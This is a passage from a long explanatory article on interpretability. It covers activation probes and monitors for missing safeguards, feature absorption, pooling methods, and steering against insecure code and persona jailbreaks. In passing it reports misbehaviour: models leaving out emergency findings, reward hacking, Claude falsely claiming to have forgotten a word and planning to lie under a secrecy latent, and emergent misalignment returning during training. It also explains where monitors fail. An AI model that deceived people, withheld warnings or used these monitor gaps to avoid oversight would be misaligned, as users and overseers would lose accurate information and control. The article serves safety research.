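| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the models mentioned the emergency when told to report only the nodule, but that prompt mainly tests whether they follow instructions. The figures in the table are more worrying because they come from requests for a detailed assessment, which don't forbid the model from mentioning an emergency.

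In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although only nine of its answers to the less restrictive one were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, once calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results show that a model can still report a danger when given a narrow request.

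The length of the answer seems to affect whether models mention the danger. With a single question about the nodule, the first four models wrote 189 characters on average and almost never mentioned the danger. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the danger 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still never did.

These results are behavioural, so they fit several internal explanations. The model might represent the emergency but fail to report it, just as models sometimes recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Or the narrow instruction might stop the model from working out that the finding is an emergency. Measuring a hazard feature for the finding under both instructions would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the instruction comes before the scan description. These models process text from left to right, so if the description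 came first, its activations would be identical under either instruction.

If the hazard feature is equally active in GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the models probably differ in a protective feature that supports volunteering a warning. Lowering that feature in Opus should then make it leave out the emergency but still answer correctly when asked about it directly.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an older experiment that did look inside a model that withheld information. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising it to twice its highest observed value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer. In a different conversation, raising a latent for secrecy made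 Claude plan to lie to the user.

A secrecy latent can make a model hide something, and an honesty latent can make it more forthcoming. But an intervention that reveals the word doesn't show why Claude withheld it. To attribute the withholding to a suppressed protective feature, the researchers would also have to show that the honesty latent was less active than it is when Claude answers truthfully, and that this lower activity caused Claude to withhold the word.

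## What does this mean for detectors and monitors?

Monitors that read a model's activations usually look for an active danger signal, which works if the network has one. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score). The company built probes that detect it. But a network may have no such signal for a missing safeguard, so a monitor might have to track the features that represent safeguards instead.

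Each of the three accounts of how a model recognises danger suggests a rule for raising an alarm. The hazard rule flags a function when a hazard feature is active. The presumption rule flags it whenever a protective feature is inactive. The context rule flags it when a risk context is active and the protective feature is inactive.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a monitor examines 10,000 functions. Of these, 1,000 copy data of unknown length, and 100 of those lack a length check. The copy feature is active on exactly the 1,000 functions that copy such data. The protective feature is active on 95% of the 900 that have a length check, and on no others. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are dangerous.

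| Rule | Checked copies with an active protective feature | Functions flagged | Dangerous ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | 95% | 9,145 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Context | 95% | 145 | 100 | 69% |
| Presumption | 80% | 9,280 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Context | 80% | 280 | 100 | 36% |

Both rules catch every dangerous function, but the presumption rule also flags about 9,000 harmless ones. A better protective feature would hardly help, because even with a perfect one, the rule would still flag the 9,000 functions that copy nothing.

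The context rule depends heavily on the protective feature. If *r* is the share of checked copies on which that feature is active, then

precision = unchecked / (unchecked + (1 − r) × checked)

To reach 90% precision here, *r* would have to be almost 99%. The rule's precision also falls as code gets safer. If only 10 of the 1,000 copies lacked a check, a feature with *r* at 95% would give about 50 false alarms for 10 real dangers, a precision of 17%.

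An imprecise copy feature causes false alarms too. Suppose it is also active on 500 functions that copy short fixed strings, such as "Smith". These functions need no check, so the protective feature is inactive and the context rule flags them all. At 95%, the number of flags rises from 145 to 645 and precision falls to 16%.

If a hazard feature is active on 70 of the unchecked copies and 20 other functions, the hazard rule has 78% precision but misses 30 dangers. The monitor misses a danger when a hazard feature fails to activate, whereas it raises a false alarm when a protective feature fails to activate.

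False alarms matter less if a second, more careful reviewer examines whatever the monitor flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe that takes little compute checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it, and the full system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. The context rule would pass on 1.5% of the functions in the example, or 2.8% with the weaker protective feature, so even 36% precision could be good enough for a first stage. The presumption rule would pass on more than 91%, which would save almost no compute.

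### Why an inactive feature is weak evidence

The 95% figure is invented, but sparse-autoencoder latents often do fail to activate where it seems they should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one reason, which it calls feature absorption.

Suppose a network represents "length check" along one direction and "uses `sizeof`" along another. The check in `store_name` activates both. An autoencoder could describe it in two ways:

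| Latents in the dictionary | Active on the check in `store_name` |
|---|---|
| "Length check" and "uses `sizeof`" | Both |
| "Length check" and "length check that uses `sizeof`" | Only the more specific one |

The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but training favours descriptions with fewer active latents. This pushes the autoencoder towards learning the more specific latent and leaving the general one inactive. Someone who monitored only the "length check" latent would conclude that `store_name` had no check.

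Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which a specific feature could be active only when a general one was. The general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent took on the general feature's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the autoencoder's training loss in this setting, so it isn't just a sign of poor training.

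Later work found that absorption is broader than the original measure suggested. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%. Manual inspection found cases that the original measure had missed, so the benchmark added partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing signal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a latent for numerical quantities may stop activating on dates or percentages once the dictionary has separate latents for them, which makes the general latent less reliable for later uses.

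These failures may not be spread evenly. In the worked example, the protective feature is inactive on 45 checked copies. If one project always writes its length checks in the same absorbed style, most of the 45 could come from that project. The monitor would then flag nearly every copy in that project while seeming to work very well on the rest.

When a latent misses a concept, the information is often still in the network. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains how researchers measure absorption. They look for tokens on which the main latent fails but a linear probe still gives the right answer, then check whether another active latent points in the probe's direction. The test only works because the probe can detect what the main latent misses. A monitor meant to detect a missing check should therefore use a trained probe, or at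 least a group of related latents, rather than one latent with a suitable label.

Absorption could also create a latent that looks like a hazard feature. Because every checked copy is a copy, an autoencoder might learn one latent for checked copies and another for all other copies. The second would be active only on unchecked copies, although the network itself might not have combined "copy" with "unchecked".

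### What a trained probe can use

Some monitors add up the activations of latents that a researcher picked because they seem related to harm. None of those latents responds to a safeguard, so adding a length check doesn't lower the total. If the network has no hazard feature for unchecked copies, the closest latent on the list may be one for buffer copies in general. The monitor would then flag all 1,000 copies in the example, with 10% precision.

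A linear probe can give the protective feature a negative weight:

score = copy − check

This is the subtraction inside `ReLU(copy − check)`, so if each feature is 0 or 1, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the context rule. The probe can work even if the network has no hazard feature, as long as the copy and check features are both available in the activations it reads.

Classifiers trained on latents can also use negative weights, so the limitation comes from hand-picking only harm-related latents, not from using latents in general. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes using sparse autoencoders outperformed probes on raw activations when inference compute was limited.

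Whether a probe learns the right weights depends on its training data. A probe can't learn to use the copy feature from pairs of checked and unchecked copies, because every example contains a copy. If trained only on such pairs, it may apply the presumption rule and flag most of a real codebase. Adding ordinary functions with no copy and no check would make the copy feature useful for distinguishing safe code from unsafe code.

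Negative weights are risky because a probe can learn to treat anything that accompanies safe examples as a safeguard. A 2024 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that trained classifiers relied on a feature that was spuriously correlated with harmlessness in their training data. Even a well-trained monitor can still fail, because a check that does nothing can activate a protective feature.

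### Where in the text is a missing check?

Most probes score each token, but a monitor has to give one verdict for a whole function or conversation. Pooling combines the token scores into a single score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common methods. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, mean pooling averages the scores, and attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. Another option is to take the highest score of any token.

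The highest score suits a hazard in one place, because harmless text around it doesn't dilute it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this with requests for help with cyberattacks, hidden in very long prompts full of ordinary code. They trained these probes only on shorter prompts:

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
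|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and in a prompt that long, a brief harmful request barely changes the mean score. Taking the highest token score avoids this problem but lets any single token cause a false alarm, and one variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the highest seems to be a good compromise. Training the attention probe on long prompts also eliminated most of its misses, leaving 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

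A missing check has no token of its own, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a monitor can read only the protective feature, and that feature is active at one token of a checked function:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The highest value of 1 − check is 1, because most tokens in any function aren't checks. An unchecked function gives the same result, so this monitor would flag everything. It needs to find the highest value of the protective feature first and subtract afterwards:

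absence = 1 − highest(check)

This gives 0 for the checked function and 1 for an unchecked one. Combining this value with the highest value of the copy feature gives the context rule for a whole function. The rule still fails if a function makes two copies and checks only one, because that check cancels the alarm for both.

The risky operation, however, occurs at a specific token. If attention has brought information about the check to `strcpy`, a probe can compute copy − check at that token, and taking the highest score over all tokens then works as it would for any hazard. This also works when a function has two copies and only one is checked, because the unchecked copy keeps its high score. So taking the maximum works for a missing check only if the network or the probe has first compared the check with the operation that needs it.

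### How production probes combine tokens

In published descriptions from 2026, four companies favor probe methods that pick out local evidence. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compare several designs with their own probe for Reflection AI's model Beam.

| Company | How the probe combines tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps a running average and raises a flag if it ever crosses the threshold |
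| Google DeepMind | Takes the highest attention-weighted average in any short window |
| OpenAI | Uses attention that gradually discounts older tokens |
| Reflection AI | Carries a running memory and takes the highest token score in each stretch of text |

OpenAI also uses activation probes as the lowest layer of monitoring for its own agents, below a reviewing model and an investigative agent, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026).

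The Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI probes are meant to detect harmful requests or harmful help, which usually appear somewhere in the text. Cunningham and colleagues build this into Anthropic's training method by weighting the loss towards tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless passage before one becomes harmful, and the weighting lets the probe classify that passage as harmless without a penalty.

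When the danger is an omission, the safe and unsafe versions may share an opening that already contains the risk, and the safe one adds a safeguard later. Medical advice might give a dose in the first sentence and the caveat for liver disease in the last. A probe that flagged the dose immediately would often be wrong, and if one flag blocks the rest of the answer, the caveat would come too late to cancel it. A probe that waited for the caveat could flag the advice only after the user had read it. Monitors for missing safeguards therefore need to wait for a natural end point, such as the end of a function, before they treat an absence as evidence.

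Reflection AI's probe keeps a running memory, which could help when the safeguard comes first, since a length check early in a function could lower the score at a later copy. The probe located harmful stretches of text better than a version without memory, scoring 0.884 against 0.835. The measure counts only results with few false alarms, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The two versions were almost equal on whole conversations, at 0.950 and 0.939. But Alfano and colleagues tested cyber misuse, where the memory may have helped by tracking a user's intent rather than safeguards.

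Last-token pooling has an advantage because the model has read the whole text by that point. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that it gave an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of compliance, compared with 0.885 for the highest-scoring token and 0.853 for the mean. None of those texts was longer than 512 tokens. For code flaws, however, Wiryadi found that the highest-scoring token or short stretch worked best in all five models. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that omissions explain the different results, so developers should choose a pooling method by testing it on the kind of omission they want to catch.

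### Letting other code supply the expectation

A protective feature's inactivity means more if the monitor knows how active the feature should be. Security researchers faced a similar problem long before they studied activations. In 2013, Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced Chucky, a tool that finds missing checks by comparing a function with others in the same project. It looks for functions that handle similar data or make similar calls, then lists the conditions that they test. For each condition, it calculates roughly

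gap = share of similar functions that test it − (1 if this function tests it, otherwise 0)

If nine out of ten similar functions check a length and this one doesn't, the gap is 0.9. The function's largest gap determines how suspicious it is.

Chucky can be used without knowing why a check matters, but it relies on most of the project being right. If only one function in ten has the check, the nine unsafe functions each show a gap of just 0.1, and the tool mostly misses them. This is a real concern for overflow guards, which most C code on the internet leaves out, according to *Broken by Default*.

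Other tools look for missing permission checks in web applications. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these tools, including RoleCast, which compares the checks for different user roles; MACE, which compares them across paths through a program; and FixMeUp, which also repairs missing checks. These tools are precise when their assumptions about an application hold, but they tend to depend on one language or framework.

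Yang and colleagues' own system, FLINT, combines a language model with program analysis. The model lists every place where a web request reads or changes stored data, along with the checks that seem to protect each one. FLINT accepts the list of risky operations as given, but it counts a check only after a separate program has verified that the check applies to this user and this record, runs on every path to the operation, and stops the request if the check fails. This is a strict form of the context rule, because FLINT can raise an alarm based on the model's output alone but needs verification to dismiss it.

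They tested FLINT on 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, using the same language model for every method:

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Model's list of checks taken on trust | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI, a coding agent | 97.1% | 22.9% |

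Listing the risks and checks separately helped the model find more flaws, and verifying the checks then improved both measures again. The coding agents, which could read the whole project, did better still. But FLINT did better than the agents on 41 flaws that Yang and colleagues had discovered themselves, identifying the operation behind 28 of them, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex CLI. It also cost a fraction of what Claude Code did.

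FLINT is strict, so it flags many functions. In five complete applications, it reported a definite problem in 49% of the 786 functions that handle requests, so it has to rank its reports. Yang and colleagues read 24 of the most confident reports and judged 8 to be real or plausible, 7 to have little impact, and 9 to be mistaken. An unverified check causes a false alarm, just as an inactive protective feature does. FLINT misses problems when the model fails to list a risky operation, because FLINT never looks for a check there.

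The system found 112 previously unknown flaws in popular applications. Only 40 were missing a check, while in another 41 the application checked the wrong object. A monitor that looked only for signs of a check would probably have missed many of those 41.

FLINT also compares similar functions, much as Chucky does. In a plugin for the messaging platform Mattermost, the functions for deleting and editing a comment check whether the user owns it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment doesn't. FLINT found this flaw by comparing the functions, but it was the only one of the 112 found this way. For nearly all the others, the expectation of a check came from the model's list of operations that need protection.

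An activation monitor could borrow both ideas. A conventional program can list every buffer copy, so the monitor doesn't need a reliable copy feature. The monitor can then compare the protective feature's activation at each copy with its usual level at similar copies in the same project. If the activation is 3 or 4 at nine copies and 0.2 at the tenth, the tenth deserves attention. If it is near zero at all ten, the project may have no checks, or absorption may have hidden them, and somebody has to read the code to find out.

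### Comparing a change with the version before it

When a person or an AI agent edits existing code, a monitor can use the old version to determine which safeguards to expect in the new one. Models' activations are most informative in this situation, because a direction in activation space that classifies single functions poorly can still identify the more dangerous version in most pairs.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an agent edits 1,000 functions with checked copies and deletes the check in 20 of them. The protective feature is active on 95% of checks. A monitor that reads only the new versions flags the 20 dangerous functions and 49 safe ones, for a precision of 29%. A monitor that flags only a fall in the feature catches 19 of the 20, missing the one where the feature was inactive from the start. If the feature responds to an unchanged check the same way before and after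 the edit, this monitor raises no false alarms. If nearby edits switch the feature off in 1% of the safe functions where it was active, the monitor raises about nine false alarms and its precision is 68%.

A fall in the protective feature isn't the only dangerous change, because an edit can also introduce a new risk. The monitor should track both:

change in danger = change in need − change in protection

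| Edit | Change in need | Change in protection | Change in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the check | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Adds a copy without a check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds a copy with a check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes a copy and its check | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Moves the check to another function | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last row is a false alarm if the moved check still runs before the copy. To avoid this, the monitor has to examine the whole change rather than one function at a time. Comparing versions can't reveal a check that was never written, so the existing code still has to be searched as well.

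Studies in which a direction has to pick the safer of two versions make monitoring look easier than it is. Most real edits neither add nor remove a safeguard, but the two versions will almost always get slightly different scores. The monitor therefore needs a threshold for how large a drop in score to report, and developers can set it only by testing ordinary edits such as renamed variables and reorganised code.

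Comparing a detector's final verdicts would lose most of the advantage. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) tested five deep-learning detectors on edited versions of vulnerable programs. The verdict changed only about 2% of the time when an edit left the flaw in place, but when an edit removed the flaw, the detectors still labelled the program vulnerable in about 84% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, the fix corrects the amount of memory that a program reserves. If a detector labels both versions vulnerable, reversing the fix won't change its verdict either. These detectors are older and smaller than current language models, but the models that Wiryadi tested also gave the same answer for both members of most pairs. A monitor should therefore compare the underlying scores or activations instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

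Developers can compare versions of a model in the same way, which is how OpenAI found the weakened assistant features in GPT-4o. A company could run this comparison after every round of training and investigate when known protective features weaken. Some of these changes will be harmless, because an autoencoder trained on the old model may fit the new one less well. Tracking unrelated features too would show whether the protective ones have weakened more than the others.

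## What does this mean for steering?

When a protective feature is inactive, developers may want to restore it by steering. Many interventions try to remove the features that cause bad behaviour, but this can't fix a failure where a safeguard never became active.

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder contributes its activation *a* times a fixed direction *d*, and removing the latent subtracts that contribution from the activations *x*:

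x′ = x − a × d

If *a* is zero, x′ equals x and the model writes exactly the same text. Suppose a model leaves out a length check because the latent that normally prompts one is inactive, and no hazard latent is active either. A developer could remove every hazard latent in the dictionary without changing a word of the code. Multiplying the protective latent by ten wouldn't help, since ten times zero is still zero. The developer has to add something:

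| Intervention | Along the hazard direction | Along the protective direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the hazard latent | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the protective latent by 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 along the hazard direction | −3 | 0 |
| Add 3 along the protective direction | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting a fixed amount changes the activations, but it restores the safeguard only if the network represents hazards and safeguards as opposite ends of one direction.

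Removing an active latent can even make the problem worse. The `copy` latent is active whenever the model writes a buffer overflow, so someone looking for the cause could easily identify it. But the model may need that latent to recognise that the code needs a check.

*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) takes the removal approach. It identifies representations that contribute to vulnerable code and intervenes when the model begins to access them. This makes sense for a flaw with an active cause, such as a learned pattern of disabling certificate checks. If the model omits a check because nothing prompted it to write one, there may be no point at which to intervene.

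### Mean differences move both features

Most methods for steering code models avoid having to choose between hazard and protective features. They use the average activations for safe code minus the average for vulnerable code. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network has one feature of each kind:

| | Protective feature | Hazard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average on safe code | 4 | 1 |
| Average on vulnerable code | 1 | 3 |
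| Difference | +3 | −2 |

Adding this difference raises the protective feature by 3 and lowers the hazard feature by 2. If the network has no hazard feature, the vector only raises the protective feature, and it can still work. Because steering can work under either account, a developer doesn't need to know which one is right, and successful steering doesn't show which one is.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives an example involving a safeguard. Adding a code-security vector made a model handle input properly, and subtracting it made the model handle the same input insecurely. The vector had the strongest effect in layers 13 to 15.

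*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) computes separate secure and insecure directions in the model's weights. The paper attributes its best results to a training method that makes these directions easier to distinguish. However, an insecure direction records what training on insecure code changed, which could include a weakening of protective features.

A mean-difference vector also includes everything else that distinguishes the two groups. If the safe programs are longer or more often broken, the vector will push the model towards long or broken programs too.

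### Steering for safe code that works

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* addresses broken code with DuoSteer, a method that adds two vectors. The safety vector is safe code minus vulnerable code. The correctness vector is safe code that works minus safe code that doesn't. The researchers set attention heads to zero to find which ones most affected the model's preference for each property, and DuoSteer adds the corresponding vector at those heads.

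They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 274 programming tasks. A conventional code scanner, CodeQL, looked for flaws, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each program did its job.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable: unsteered | Vulnerable: safety vector | Vulnerable: both vectors | Correct: unsteered | Correct: safety vector | Correct: both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
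| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 94.1% |

The paper reports that DuoSteer lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 percentage points and raised correctness by 7.5, although the average fall in vulnerability in the rows above is 26.1. The safety vector alone lowered vulnerability by about 21 points but also lowered correctness by 6.

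The most striking result is the fall to zero for unsafe deserialisation, a flaw that lets an attacker run code through stored data. But this is weak evidence about missing checks, because most of the fixes in the training pairs replace a dangerous call with a safe one. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's web page, is a better example because added checks are the most common fix. Steering worked very well for cross-site scripting but did almost nothing for path traversal.

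The paper suggests that steering works better when the training pairs share a consistent kind of fix, since inconsistent differences tend to cancel out when averaged. That would explain the weak result for path traversal, where most pairs had no clear kind of fix, but the explanation came after the results and is based on five types of flaw.

Steering could lower the vulnerability rate by making the model add safeguards or by reducing the need for them, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that the model added any. In one of the training pairs, the vulnerable program writes product reviews to files, while the safe one stores them in a database, which removes the risky file operation. Counting how often steered programs keep the risky operation and add a check would show how much of the improvement comes from added safeguards.

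The zero also depends on how the model generates text. In the main test, the model always output the most likely next token. When the researchers let it sample from several likely tokens, as chatbots usually do, steering still helped. But for deserialisation, the combined score (the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without the flaw) rose only to 39.6%, compared with 94.1% in the main test. The researchers also chose the best steering settings using the test tasks. When they chose settings on separate data, the combined score still improved for four of the five types of flaw.

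The safety vector's effect depends heavily on which heads it is applied to. Applying it to the heads with the largest measured effects lowered vulnerability by about 21 points, compared with about 9 for the heads with the most accurate probes. This fits the near-zero correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect.

Warning the model in the prompt about likely flaws lowered vulnerability by about 25 points, nearly as much as DuoSteer did, but also lowered correctness by about 18 points. When a warning worked, it changed the activations at the most influential safety head in a direction almost perpendicular to the safety vector. So there seems to be more than one way to make the model write safer code, and we shouldn't treat the safety vector as the model's only representation of safety.

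DuoSteer uses separate vectors for each type of flaw, but a shared one may be enough within a narrower field. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) steers models away from misusing cryptographic functions. It computes secure-minus-misuse vectors for many programs and extracts a direction their repairs share. Using one direction per model improved overall security in all five models tested, across several languages and kinds of misuse.

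### A model that recognises the flaw but writes it anyway

Sometimes the relevant information is active in the model but doesn't affect the code it writes. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) explains the findings of the preprint *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (April 2026). A model that writes an insecure program will often identify and fix the flaw when asked whether the program is vulnerable. The model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but this signal has no effect until the final layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code outweighs it. Steering vectors for each type of flaw strengthen the signal in the final layer and reduce insecure code by up to 74%.

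On this account, removing the model's representation of risk would be a mistake, because it helps the model notice risks in what it is writing and could prompt it to add a check. But raising the vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet makes vulnerable code more likely. When Anthropic did this, the model wrote a buffer overflow. Both could reasonably be called danger features, so a developer can't tell from that label whether to raise or lower a feature and has to test its effect on the code.

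The claim that models recognise their own flaws also needs a comparison with safe code, since a model that finds fault with everything would pass the same test. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) found that several models review code poorly when asked for a yes-or-no answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recognised only 23% of vulnerable programs and 74% of secure ones, but a linear probe on its activations reached 79% accuracy on a balanced test set. The studies used different models and questions, but this result fits the idea that the information is present in the model but poorly used, both when it reviews code and when it writes it.

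### Adding a correction only when there is a risk

Yu and colleagues use these probes to decide when to steer. They compute a correction vector for each of nine types of flaw. Before the model writes each token, the probes check the activations for signs of each flaw, and the method adds only the corrections for the flaws that the probes detect:

x′ = x + (strength × correction), if the probe signals a risk

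The strength falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, because repeated corrections can build up and damage the text. These are the shares of generated programs that CodeQL considered secure when the corrections were mean differences:

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Unsteered | Corrections added | Corrections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83.8% | 84.7% | 78.8% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
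| 14B | 87.8% | 88.5% | 87.1% |

A small network that calculated a new correction for each situation did slightly better on the 7B model, at 85.7%. The method helped the 14B model very little and the 3B model only slightly more.

Reversing the corrections barely made the 7B and 14B models less secure. Because the two columns come from different procedures, this may not be the same asymmetry that OpenAI found with assistant features, where restoring the protective features did more than removing them. To reverse the corrections, the researchers subtracted those for all nine flaws at every token, and they suggest that some may have cancelled each other out. Sandoval also lists combining vectors for several flaws as an open problem.

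Using the probes to control when the method steers works better than steering all the time. With another kind of correction vector on the 7B model, it raised the share of secure programs from 81.7% to 84.3% and the share of ordinary programming problems solved from 77.0% to 82.0%. Conditional steering is similar to the context rule for monitors.

But steering requires earlier detection than monitoring does, because a length check has to come before the copy it protects. If the probe detects a risk only once the model has written `strcpy(buf, input)`, the correction comes too late, unless the model goes back and edits the code. Before that point, the missing check isn't yet a flaw, because the model may be about to write it. The probe therefore has to detect that a risky operation is coming. The falling strength is also a problem in long programs, where the correction might mostly fade before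 the model writes the risky copy.

### Blocking harmful changes during training

Another option is to stop training from weakening a protective feature in the first place. *BLOCK-EM* does this for emergent misalignment. The researchers selected 20 latents in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause the problem in a healthy model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they compared these latents with those of a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. They added a penalty for each latent that moved in the harmful direction:

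penalty for latents that training tends to raise = ReLU(new − original)²

penalty for latents that training tends to lower = ReLU(original − new)²

The second line protects features that training would otherwise suppress. If one of these latents has an activation of 3 in the original model and training lowers it to 1, the penalty is 4. Penalising both kinds of change worked better than penalising only one, which suggests that suppressed protective features are part of the problem.

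However, if a protective latent is at zero in the original model on all of the training text, it can't fall any further, so the penalty stays at zero. A latent that becomes active only when a user is in crisis might never be active on financial advice, so training could damage it without increasing the penalty.

The method reduced misaligned answers by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice in their training data nearly as well as before. Twenty randomly chosen latents had no such effect.

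These results come from one pass through the training data. The researchers considered three explanations for why misalignment returned over more passes, even with a strong penalty:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The latents changed their meaning | Check whether the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well | It did, so this seems less likely |
| Later layers worked around the penalty | Prevent layers 21 to 32 from changing | Misalignment still returned |
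| Other features in layer 20 or earlier took over | Restore the original model's layer-20 activations while the model writes | Misalignment disappeared |

The third explanation fits best. The researchers also found new latents in layer 20 that could steer the misaligned model, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. So the features that BLOCK-EM holds in place affect the behaviour, but the model can also become misaligned in other ways. Training rewards those other ways whenever they help the model fit the bad advice.

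### Setting a floor for the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead intervene while a model is running. They had three open models play 275 characters, from analysts and tutors to ghosts and pirates, and recorded the activations. For each model, they subtracted the average for the characters from the average for its ordinary answers, and they call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high value along it means the model is behaving much as it usually does.

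Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for this value. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, then

x′ = x − v × min(v · x − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. It changes nothing above τ and raises anything below τ to exactly that level. Ordinary steering adds the same amount every time. With invented numbers:

| Value before | With a floor of 2 | With 2 added every time |
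|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 2 | −1 |

This method suits a protective signal that is sometimes absent, because it intervenes most when the signal is weakest. The researchers set the floor near the average for the model's ordinary answers and applied it in several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But such jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the original models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the setting that best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving performance.

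A model can also drift from its usual persona without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while talking about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama's replies didn't treat a distressed user's situation as an emergency. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the replies identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. This is only one example, but in it capping restored a warning that the model had left out.

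Drift doesn't always lead to harm. When a model played a character, its position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52 across the three models). An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. This fits the earlier formula for malice, since a low value on the axis removes some protection but the harm still has to come from the character.

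Choosing the floor is hard. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set for English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in some language fall below the English floor, capping will alter them even when nothing is wrong. If they are far above it, the model could drift a long way before the floor has any effect. BLOCK-EM avoids this by comparing each latent with the original model's activation on the same text, so the expected level changes with the input.

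Capping has a different advantage. It is applied after training ends, so no further training pushes the model to get around the floor, though an attacker might still find a way. Lu and colleagues tested only models without reasoning training, with Qwen's thinking mode switched off, and they expect that a single direction misses parts of the assistant persona.

### A writer and a reviewer need different steering

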